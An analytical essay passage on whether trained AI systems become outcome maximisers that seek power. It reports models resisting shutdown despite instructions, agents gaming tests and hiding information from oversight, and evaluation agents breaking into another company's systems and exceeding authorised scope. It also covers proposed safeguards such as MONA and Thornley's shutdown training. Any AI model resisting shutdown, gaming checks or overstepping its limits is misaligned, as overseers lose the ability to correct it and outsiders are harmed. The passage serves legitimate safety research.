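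A Minecraft example shows how such extreme odds could arise. Its world has a billion cells, each containing one of 440 types of block. Suppose a world is valuable only if ten million particular cells contain the right blocks. The chance that a random world qualifies is then about 1 in 2 to the power of 88 million. The toy calculation gives 44 million bits per list, or 5.5 terabytes for a million lists. So the theorem can produce a prohibitive number of bits if safe outcomes are rare enough and there is enough uncertainty about which ones are attainable. It doesn't establish that either condition holds in the real world.

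Because of the attainability factor, the bound unexpectedly gets smaller as the agent gains power over the world. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have A = 1, and the bound would shrink to D, because the designer would only have to single out one good outcome. The bound is therefore largest for an agent that plans perfectly but faces limits that the designer can't predict.

### When one judgement covers many outcomes

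The Minecraft player would need only an 11-megabyte (88-million-bit) blueprint of the city, not 5.5 terabytes, because the same blueprint identifies every world that contains the city, whatever is in the other cells. Theorem 1 excludes such shortcuts by assuming that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other, so the designer in effect has to send a new blueprint for each contingency.

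Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer Theorem 2 as a partial answer. The theorem groups outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, except that A is the greatest attainability of any cell.

As with the four-state tree, the answer depends on what the modeller counts as one outcome, and the difference can be enormous. Suppose each outcome includes a record of 30 coin tosses that nobody controls or cares about. No complete outcome can then have an attainability much above one in a billion, so with B at 0.001 Theorem 1 gives a bound of more than half a gigabyte. If we group together outcomes that differ only in the tosses, the tosses no longer add to the bound.

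Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping won't help much in the coding-agent example. They assume a deterministic environment in which the outcomes in each cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so the factor of a million or a billion remains.

They describe this as an extreme form of a natural assumption, but the result depends heavily on it. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If the outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell's attainability is one in a million and the bound is about half a megabyte. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one is attainable is about 1 in 1,000, and the bound is about 500 bytes. With a million independent outcomes in the cell, that probability is 63 per cent and the bound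 is just over 6 bits.

For the groupings people care about, the truth is probably closer to independence. If one road is closed, an agent delivering a parcel can usually take another, and finding a way round obstacles is a large part of what makes an agent competent. The assumption is more plausible if a cell contains only near-copies of one outcome, such as the same route driven a second later. The strength of the theorem therefore depends on how far human values generalise. The bound is large if expressing those values takes millions of unrelated judgements, but it may be tiny if a few broad judgements cover most cases.

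One broad judgement might even be enough. Suppose "the grid carries on as it would have without the agent" is a cell that the agent can reach with a probability of 0.99. With B at 0.001, Theorem 2 then requires only about 4 bits, which fits the common-sense view that telling a machine to do nothing takes little information. But an agent with this objective would be useless. And because the objective depends on results and not conduct, a maximiser might still make the result more certain by stopping other people from touching the grid.

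### Preferences, timing and perfect maximisation

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain, but people have spent thousands of years making good outcomes easier to reach. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues similarly give three reasons why the world without an agent carries information about human preferences: people have already improved it, they continue to improve it, and evolution has fitted their preferences to it. For example, people want oxygen and live on a planet that has it.

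If one attainable outcome in ten were safe in the toy case, instead of one in 1,000, even an uninformed proxy would succeed a tenth of the time. Raising this to one half would take 0.74 bits per list instead of 4. But people have arranged the world around what they can do, and a much more capable agent could reach many outcomes that nobody has prepared for, including the removal of oxygen. The independence assumption is therefore less accurate for an agent with roughly human abilities than for the superintelligent agent Marklund and colleagues have in mind.

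The argument also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, so the designer has to prepare for every list. If the agent could first report which list was attainable and then wait for instructions, about 4 bits would be enough, instead of 4 million. Marklund and colleagues agree that an agent should be able to do better by updating its objective as it goes. Like regular inspection, this works only if the agent cooperates.

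Finally, the theorem assumes perfect maximisation. Suppose an agent in the toy case pursues its proxy perfectly half the time and otherwise follows an uninformed policy worth 0.6. To average 0.5 overall, it needs to average only 0.4 when it maximises, and the information needed falls from 4 bits per list to 3. If it maximises no more than a sixth of the time, it stays at or above the threshold with no information at all. This isn't very reassuring if each episode of maximising could do permanent harm, since a one-in-six chance of losing everything would then count as safe. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, a designer with any positive number of bits can find a proxy that improves on the contemporary value if the agent optimises it weakly enough.

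The paper says that its results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. It also notes that developers often stop training early and deploy systems with fixed parameters, and that these systems are not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective in use. The theorem would cover them only if they behaved as though they were optimising one, and whether they do is a separate question.

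### Could human text supply the bits?

Besides using yes-or-no comparisons, developers train a language model on a huge amount of human writing before it receives any feedback. Much of that writing is about what people want, fear and regret. In Marklund and colleagues' model, everything the designer conveys counts as a message, and the proxy can't carry more bits about the true reward than the message contains. Ten terabytes of text, a plausible size for a large training set, has 20,000 times as many bits as the half gigabyte in the table. If just one bit in 20,000 revealed something new about the true reward, the text would contain enough information to supply that half gigabyte, though it would still fall far short if the objective needed millions of terabytes.

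Text could also reduce the number of bits a designer needs. It describes how the world works as well as what people value, so it contains information about which outcomes are likely to be attainable. A designer who can use this information doesn't have to prepare for a million equally likely lists. The theorem excludes this possibility too, because it assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals.

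However, information about human values counts only if it is in the objective, which is why MIRI distinguishes understanding values from having them. A developer might try to put it there by pointing the objective at a concept the model has already learned. Selecting one of 1,000 learned concepts takes only about 10 bits, but it is hard to select the right one because "what people want" and "what people would say they want" may be similar concepts that match on nearly all the training data.

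The text would also have to be informative about the highest-ranked outcomes, because an agent that maximises perfectly picks the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. That outcome may involve things nobody has ever written about. A proxy based on a million books about ordinary life could therefore rank middling outcomes accurately but the top ones poorly.

Collecting more feedback doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information about people's values. If that capacity stays fixed, more data can't reduce the error below a certain level. For example, if all the raters miss the same fault in a piece of code, more ratings from them won't reveal it. The capacity required also grows with the complexity of the values. Once a system has learned all the useful signal, further optimisation can make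 it fit the quirks of the channel instead. This would be consistent with reports of sycophancy, in which models tell people what they want to hear.

Even a very large number of bits does not guarantee safety, because Theorem 1 gives only a minimum. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use a railway junction to show how a proxy can be right almost everywhere and still fail. Two trains are approaching, and an agent controls two switches. People value letting both trains go straight on at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7, turning only the first at 0.4, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent's values are identical except that it gives the crash a 1. As the agent gets better at optimising, a crash becomes certain.

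Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state of the world perfect, and value some states more than others, a proxy with even one wrong value can lead to the worst state. With a million states, a proxy could be correct about 999,999 and still do this. They show that such a proxy can exist, but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. A random error would seldom fall on the worst state and also rank it above all the others.

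The result is less severe when people are easier to satisfy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 states are perfect and the others vary in value. A proxy leads reliably to the worst state only if it undervalues all 100 perfect states and overvalues a bad one, so it must be wrong about at least 101 states.

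## Whether training produces systems that maximise outcomes

The theorems so far describe agents that already maximise some objective. Whether a trained system does this depends partly on what its developers rewarded. Developers of language models usually combine several methods that reward different things.

### What each training method rewards

A language model is first trained to imitate text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word the writer used. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, its penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be about 0.7. The penalty doesn't depend on what happens in the world afterwards, which is why Marklund and colleagues class imitation as a deontological objective.

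Imitation can still teach a system to pursue outcomes, because people pursue them. A model that copies strong chess players will mostly play to win, even though it was trained only to match their moves. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue more generally that if the training data shows people pursuing a goal, we can usefully describe a good imitator as pursuing a similar one.

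Developers then often train the model on human feedback. People choose between pairs of responses, and developers fit a second network that gives each response a score r to match those choices. A common formula is

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If response A scores one point more than response B, the scoring network predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier version, which was trained only by imitation. Raters can reward honest conduct as well as good results, but only if they notice it.

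Reinforcement learning on checkable results needs no rater, because a program runs the tests or compares the final answer with the correct one. Every way of passing earns the same reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that such an objective could reward an agent for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it. For the same reason, a method the designers would have forbidden earns as much as a brilliant one.

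Suppose the delivery robot drives through a red light and arrives two minutes early. Imitation training penalises this, because the drivers the robot copies stopped at red lights. Human raters penalise it if the video they watch includes the junction. A program that checks only the arrival time rewards it.

This is the best support for step 2 because it gives a reason to expect that the agent will care about outcomes, which competence alone does not. But training can select a system for its results without making it pursue results.

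### Selection by results and pursuit of results

Suppose a coding system attempts an honest repair nine times in ten, and these repairs pass the tests 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining tenth of attempts, it takes a shortcut that always passes. If each round of training makes the system imitate its own passing attempts, the shortcut's share of attempts rises from 10 per cent to 22, 41, 63 and then 81 per cent over four rounds. The calculation is the same whether the system has the goal of passing the tests or is only acquiring a habit.

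If we block the shortcut, we can tell whether a system was using it out of habit or in order to pass. If it was habit, the system will try the shortcut anyway or fall back on a legitimate repair. If its goal is to pass, it will look for other ways to do so, including ones that training never rewarded. Even then, it may drop the goal once the task is over. The argument for catastrophe requires a more durable goal, because seizing control takes time.

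A LessWrong commenter drew a similar distinction between two programming agents. One searches for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. Training has shaped the other to write code, and it might understand the argument for taking over the world without being motivated by it. The commenter added that people work in both ways, since reaching the Moon required reasoning backwards from the result, while experts in an established field mostly see the right move at once.

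Marklund and colleagues' caveat about deployed systems applies here too: once developers freeze a system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, it is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective. However, a system with frozen weights can still choose actions by their expected outcomes. A chess program with fixed weights, for example, can search through thousands of moves and pick the one most likely to win.

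Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks contain anything like a planner with a separately stored goal. They argue that a planner that could serve any goal would have to retain a lot of information that is useless for its present tasks, so training should favour more specialised mechanisms. In their view, describing a system's goals is only a way of summarising its behaviour.

They also argue that even an explicit search for the best plan need not make a system pursue an objective coherently. In their example, a hospital system uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the plan least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. If N is very large, they expect the winning plan to be something like cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. They don't expect a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the classifier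 was trained on past medical plans and would not give such a plan an extreme score.

That seems right for a classifier that only reads plans, but training on checkable results would also test what the plans achieve. If the reward required the patient to recover, a system that cleaned the theatre forever would earn no reward, and training would push it towards plans that work. The example shows that an internal score need not become the system's real aim, but it is weaker evidence about systems trained on long tasks with real consequences.

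### Counting the goals that fit the training

Many different goals could have produced the same behaviour in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the system's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is the video game CoinRun, where the designers always placed a coin at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

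Krakovna and Kramar then consider a system in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. They assume that none of the states it could reach from there came up in training. Swapping the rewards of those states therefore doesn't affect training, so every rearranged goal is still compatible with it. They can then apply the retargetability theorem that Turner and Tadepalli proved for reward functions in general. If a sufficiently patient system can reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

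In their model, shutting down gives a reward only once, while a recurring state gives its reward at every step. Suppose the system can go straight to any of three recurring states and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to shutdown and the three states, and the theorem guarantees that staying on is better in at least 18 of them. With rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, staying on is better in all 24, because even when shutdown gets the 10, collecting 6 at every step is worth 60 in total. But if we subtract 12 from each reward, shutting down is better in all 24, because the system then loses points at every step it keeps running.

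Krakovna and Kramar rule out that case by assuming that no reward is negative. They also assume that the system learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with the system's behaviour in training. They further assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the system is patient, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The system must also not have experienced shutdown in training. If developers include shutdowns there, a goal with swapped rewards may no longer fit the system's behaviour and so be excluded from the compatible set.

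The most disputed of these assumptions is that the goal is chosen at random. Belrose and Pope criticise the same assumption in a related argument, presented by Carlsmith, about scheming, where a system behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. According to that argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whereas a system that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore "more" possible schemers that would do well in training, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

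Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They describe a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so among all the functions that get the 992 examples right, the share that also get at least half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard software to compute. The network still learned to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training instead produced a network that was 98.5 per cent accurate.

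The mistake, in their view, is to give equal probability to every possibility merely because we know of no reason to favour one. A die lands on each face equally often because people designed it to. If we gave equal probability to every orientation of the die in space, we would expect it to come to rest on a corner, which almost never happens.

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that we should count programs, not functions. If programs are ten bits long, a rule that takes three bits to state leaves seven bits free, so 128 programs implement it, while only two implement a rule that takes nine bits. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules and predicts that a network will learn addition. Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, and said that we don't yet understand the real space of network weights well enough to count in it.

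A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that simplicity may not favour the intended goal either, because an instruction to pursue whatever goal the leftover bits specify is shorter than one that names helpfulness. A system that understood its situation could do well in training with almost any of those goals, since giving the right answers would serve them all. The commenter granted that such a system was far beyond the CoinRun agents, and wasn't sure that this was a good way to think about today's best language models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could reinforce misaligned goals in such a system. The system would behave as people wanted for as long as it expected them to penalise it otherwise, and the reward it earned would strengthen the goals behind that behaviour.

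Carlsmith called his own counting argument not especially principled, but he thinks it survives the comparison with addition. He imagines that Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, would show that counting can mislead us about him, but not that he dislikes Chinese food. Similarly, the fact that networks learn to add doesn't show which goals training favours, because a schemer would also answer new questions correctly.

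Belrose and Pope are right that we can't infer how likely a network is to learn each function from a count of functions, and the same applies to Krakovna and Kramar's fraction. Another commenter pointed out that the CoinRun agent's mistake was easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues fixed it by moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of training episodes, even though countless strange goals would still have fitted the data.

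But refuting an argument for scheming doesn't make scheming very unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the chance of it arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, and most of the support for such a low estimate has to come from their much briefer remarks on what training favours. For example, they say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. Step 5 also doesn't depend on scheming, since the CoinRun agent competently pursued the wrong thing without deceiving anyone.

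### Experiments with shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer, and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown, and more often without that instruction.

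In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, reanalysed the experiment. They noticed that the instructions asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which was more important. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. On this reading, the models had resisted because they misinterpreted what people wanted, rather than out of self-preservation.

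Ambiguous instructions do not seem to explain all of this behaviour. In a later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade's Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, and that in some cases models did so up to 97 per cent of the time. The wording of the prompt still had a large effect, and models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules.

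These results fit a strong tendency to finish tasks, which training on checkable results would reinforce. The chess robot disabled its switch for a similar reason, but it calculated that doing so would win it more games, while a model may only have learned to remove whatever interrupts its work. A further test could schedule the shutdown for after the last problem. Interference would then suggest that the model was trying to keep running, since the shutdown would no longer prevent it from finishing.

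Models may also be copying what people have written about them. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* asks whether language models that try to prevent changes to their weights are converging on what any clever mind would do, or acting out our predictions and fears. If they are acting out our predictions, training them on different ones should change the behaviour. A commenter replied with a more ordinary explanation, that training models to be helpful and harmless may also give them a preference for staying that way. A system that cares about its future conduct has a reason to resist changes to it, though other things it cares about may outweigh that reason. This would be instrumental convergence starting from a goal the developers wanted.

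### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 involved more capable systems, and one incident harmed an outside company. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Shah's critic cited this incident. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

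This is good evidence that current systems can pursue a task well past the limits people set for it. It also resembles step 3 on a small scale, since the agents gained access to something outside their task because it might help them do well. Breaking into another company's systems takes many steps, each of which can fail, so the agents had to keep adapting their behaviour to some end. A single habit from training is a poor explanation for that.

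As METR describes it, that goal was local. Learning how a scorer works is useful to an agent that wants a high score on this evaluation, wants reward in general, or wants to look trustworthy so that it can gain power later. We can't tell from the break-in alone which of these motives, if any, the agents had. The 700 agents also aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they communicated during the attack and one agent's idea could have spread to the rest. About 500 agents did not take part, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any competent agent in that position would have seen the same advantage and taken it.

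The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned behaviour to be less common. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, all of them in just 10 runs (about 8 per cent). If the actions had been distributed at random, we would expect about 18 runs to contain at least one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent that oversteps once is more likely to do so again in the same run. This could be because the agent has settled on a plan that requires several unsanctioned actions, or because something about the run, such as an obstacle or an unclear instruction, keeps prompting the same mistake.

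In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. The decision suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously and had not yet found a dependable way to train the behaviour out. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since a model can exceed its authority by misreading the limits, by giving them too little weight against finishing the task, or by pursuing some further aim.

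The incidents support a limited version of step 2. Some trained systems steer towards results, at least for the length of a task, and do not always stay within the limits their developers set. The incidents also support part of step 5, that training does not reliably make a system respect limits on how it gets results. They don't show that these systems have goals that outlast a task, or that they seek power for its own sake or as a general resource. Better evidence would be a system that pursued the same unintended aim across unrelated tasks, or gave up reward on one task to gain influence it could use later.

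An agent without a lasting goal could still do great damage. Money, computing power and control over its own off switch could all help it finish a year-long project assigned by its developers.

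## Giving a system preferences about conduct as well as outcomes

Step 2 of the argument is that a capable agent's utility function is about outcomes. Developers could try to make this false by scoring a system's conduct instead of its results, or by scoring both. It is hard to do this without producing a system that achieves little, or one that sets aside its concern for conduct when the stakes are high.

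### Scoring actions directly

An objective that scores only actions gives a system no reason to adopt an extreme strategy for the sake of its results. Suppose the delivery robot earns points only for driving as human drivers do. Seizing control of the traffic lights would get parcels delivered sooner, but the robot would lose points because human drivers don't do that. Once its driving matches theirs, greater competence can't raise its score.

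For the same reason, the robot will not discover a better way to deliver parcels. Marklund and colleagues see finding new methods as the advantage of rewarding outcomes, and imitation lacks that advantage. Imitation also copies faults, so if drivers go through one red light in 100, a perfect imitator will too.

Developers can also score actions by whether they follow rules. A rule against issuing the command that disables the off switch applies no matter how much the robot could gain by breaking it. But a list of prohibitions covers only what the developers thought of, and a robot with no other objective could satisfy it by doing nothing.

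Overseer approval is less restrictive. An overseer may recognise a good move that she would never have found, just as checking a proof is often easier than discovering it. A system trained on her approval can therefore do somewhat better than she could. But this risks making approval itself an outcome to pursue. A system that maximises its total approval over a month has a reason to mislead the overseer now if this earns more approval later in the month.

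### MONA

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that avoids this by judging each step separately. They called it MONA, for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA strengthens it according to

r₁ + a₁,

where r₁ is the immediate reward and a₁ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer looks ahead, but the system gets no credit for what its action actually leads to.

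Suppose a coding system writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. If it writes thorough tests, its program passes 60 per cent of the time. If it writes trivial ones, its program always passes. Ordinary training rewards the tests for the program's later success, so trivial tests get an average reward of 1 and thorough ones 0.6. Under MONA, an overseer who reads the tests might instead give the thorough ones 0.9 and the trivial ones 0.2. The system then learns to write thorough tests, even if the overseer has never realised that trivial tests are a way to cheat.

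One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments was much like this, and ordinary training did lead a language model to write tests that were too easy. In a loan-decision task, ordinary training taught a model to disguise forbidden information and pass it to its own later step. In a simple grid world, an agent learned to block a camera so it could push more boxes into a hole than its designers wanted. MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three settings, without the overseer having to detect it.

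MONA limits the system to learning long-range strategies whose value an overseer can see in advance. Training discourages a strange first step that the overseer scores low, even if it would lead to a brilliant result. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that earns reward within a single step, such as editing a test and passing it in the same action.

For the chess robot, disabling the off switch takes time now and wins games later, so under MONA the robot would get credit for it only if an overseer approved. Such training doesn't reward seeking power for later use, but it may not remove long-term aims that a language model picked up from imitating people.

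### An agent that cares about both

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes proposes giving an AI another preference alongside its objective about outcomes. His example is an AI that wants paperclips. It judges how well each possible plan fits two ideas, that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and that "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both.

An AI that cared only about whether humans were in control at the end could disempower them now and hand control back much later. A preference for humans to remain in control also covers the time in between. Byrnes thinks an AI could learn an idea that extends over time in this way, as people do with the idea of going to a football game, which includes the journey and the company as well as the result.

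One participant in the discussion of the essay considered a preference for telling the truth right now. In principle, someone could translate this preference into a ranking of final states of the world, down to the positions of atoms. But the ranking would be far too complicated to write down, and an agent that followed it would not seem to be pursuing a goal.

How the AI combines its two judgements matters a great deal. Suppose it rates how far a plan would leave people in control from 0 to 1, multiplies that rating by 100, and adds the number of paperclips the plan would produce. The table shows how three plans score as the AI becomes more productive.

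| Plan | Paperclips at first | Control | Score at first | Score at twice the output | Score at ten times the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | 100 | 1 | 200 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Skip some approvals | 115 | 0.8 | 195 | 310 | 1,230 |
| Take over | 140 | 0 | 140 | 280 | 1,400 |

The AI follows instructions at first. It skips approvals at twice its original output and takes over at ten times, although its objective has not changed. People might treat the skipped approvals as a warning if they noticed them. Making control worth 10,000 points instead of 100 would only postpone the problem, because the AI would start skipping approvals at about 133 times its original output instead of 1.33 times.

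Multiplying the two numbers would be safer. The plans would then score 100, 92 and 0, and would stay in that order if every plan's output grew by the same factor. But if skipping approvals produced 130 paperclips instead of 115, that plan would score 104 and rank first.

A developer could instead have the AI reject any plan that scores below 0.95 on control. No number of paperclips could then outweigh a takeover that the AI recognised as a takeover. The weak point would be the AI's idea of control, because an AI that compares millions of plans may find some that it wrongly thinks leave people in charge. Byrnes suggests that the AI could notice when the associations that make up an idea stop fitting together, and then lower the plan's score or ask a person. He calls this an important, hard and open question.

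A critic of *Consequentialism & corrigibility* thought the proposal too abstract to assess. The critic wanted Byrnes to invent a simple environment and define "the humans remain in control" mathematically, and noted that MIRI had worked on the problem much harder without solving it. The demand for a mathematical definition is reasonable, since the proposal's safety depends on the idea of humans remaining in control.

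### Thornley's proposal for shutdown

Elliott Thornley, who argued that avoiding sure losses doesn't require complete preferences, has a more precise proposal for a narrower problem. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

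Thornley proved a theorem that shows why this is difficult. Suppose the shutdown button has a 30 per cent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10 per cent if the agent interferes with it, and 90 per cent if the agent tries to press it. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 4, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 8.2, interfering has 9.4 and trying to press it has 4.6, so the agent interferes. If we swap the 10 and the 4, the agent tries to press the button.

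The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about the consequences of tampering with the shutdown button but not about the tampering itself. If the agent were merely indifferent between carrying on and shutting down, a small improvement to either option would make it prefer that option. Thornley therefore wants the agent to have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after such an improvement.

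He proposes that an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length, where length means how long the agent runs before it shuts down. In a ten-hour run, the chess robot would prefer 100 wins to 95. But it would have no preference between any ten-hour run and any shorter one.

As an ordinary maximiser, the robot did better by disabling its switch. Under Thornley's proposal, it would compare its options separately for each length of time it might run. If nobody switches it off, it wins 100 games by leaving the switch alone and 95 if it spends time disabling it. If it is switched off before the first game, it wins none either way. Disabling the switch is therefore never better for a given length, and sometimes worse. A preferential gap allows the robot to reason like this but doesn't force it to, so training has to teach it not to accept fewer wins at a given length in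 order to make its run longer or shorter.

### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley and his colleagues designed a reward for this purpose, called DReST. They place agents in small grid worlds, where each agent collects coins and can step on a button that makes its run longer. The agent earns reward for the share of the available coins it collects in a run of a given length. The reward falls each time the agent repeats a length it has already chosen in the same batch.

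Suppose an agent can choose a short or a long run, always collects every coin it can, and each time it chooses a length, the reward for choosing that length again is halved. Over four runs, an agent that always chooses the long run earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 1.9. An agent that chooses between the two lengths at random with equal probability earns about 2.7 on average, which is the most it can expect if it can't remember its earlier runs.

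The researchers measure neutrality as

−Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l), summed over all lengths l,

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90/10 split scores about 0.47. They measure usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects, averaged over the lengths it chooses. According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others reported in 2026 that agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both.

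The proposal assumes that resisting shutdown will use up resources in practice, such as time or computing power, so an agent that is neutral about how long it runs won't bother. Without that assumption, an agent that steps on a shutdown-delaying button half the time may not seem very safe. The grid worlds show that training can produce neutrality, but it is harder to show that a much more capable system would refuse to give up even a little of these resources to run longer in a situation unlike its training.

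Tests on language models without this training provide a baseline for judging it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, turns records of AI agents at work into shutdown tests. It uses 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections of programming and computer work, with six shutdown scenarios and ten points at which a request could arrive. It also gives the models a tool for checking whether a request is genuine, since an agent that obeyed every message telling it to stop would be easy to sabotage.

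None of the seven models complied in every scenario. Resistance reached 11.7 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, on one of the collections. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, saying they had work to finish. Thornley's training is meant to remove this kind of reason for carrying on. But Biyani and colleagues were testing obedience during ordinary work, so their results don't show that these models would resist shutdown to gain power.

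### Objections to Thornley's proposal

Thorstad doubts that the theorem describes the dangerous case, because nobody in the theorem's setup asks the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent can likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between tampering with the shutdown button after such a request and leaving it alone, so one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

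He finds some support in Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiments. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown almost eliminated resistance in GPT-5 and o3. Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs, but this fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over all others.

These models seem to have a conditional preference of the kind Thorstad describes, though its strength varies greatly with the model and the wording. Thornley has argued that it would be difficult to train agents to be averse to tampering with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that such training is necessary only if an agent would otherwise ignore a request to stop while causing a catastrophe, and that a separate argument is needed to show that it would. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but a developer might still want a safeguard that works if an agent respects people less than it seemed to.

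Thorstad also objects to how much a neutral agent can give up. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button and collect 100 in a longer one. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because each takes every coin available in the time it has. Adding coins to the longer run can make the neutral agent's loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from what people usually mean by usefulness.

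How much this matters depends on who decides how long a system runs. If a person can extend the run, the system doesn't need to prefer a longer one. It matters more when a system has to keep itself running. For example, a delivery robot that treated a flat battery as a shutdown would have no reason to spend ten minutes charging.

Neutrality about length would also fail to prevent most other forms of power-seeking. A chess robot that had no preference against being switched off might still take over other computers if this let it win more games in the same number of hours. People could then switch it off, but that would be enough only if they noticed in time and the damage was reversible.

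### Does useful work require caring about outcomes?

A more general objection is that any system capable of valuable long-range work must plan towards outcomes, and that this planning will bypass or erode its other preferences. Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) summarises an exchange that began in late 2022, in which Soares, of MIRI, defended a version of this objection.

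Karnofsky chose an example that he thought was relatively safe. In it, developers train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text, then use around ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular AI safety researcher, called Alice. Both men agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe, but they disagreed over whether training would produce one.

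Soares thinks a model can predict Alice from shallow patterns only while she is doing routine work. When her plan runs out and she must decide what to do next, the model can predict her only if it has learned habits such as clarifying the goal, gaining knowledge and options, and removing obstacles. These habits help with almost any goal. A model without them would repeat steps that looked like hers but led nowhere.

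He expects the model to learn Alice's restraint much less reliably. She doesn't murder people to fund her research, but someone in her position who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't either, because it would be a bad plan. Her behaviour therefore fits many motives. In situations unlike any in its training, the model can notice that it is failing to gain options and correct itself, but nothing similar corrects a mistake in its restraint.

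A researcher who commented on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* described spending weeks trying to prove something that turned out to be false, then asking himself why he had wanted it and how else he could get the same benefit. An AI with the same habit might look for loopholes in an instruction to stay under human control. But he gave this concern much less weight than Soares did, because he thought the habit was less central to research.

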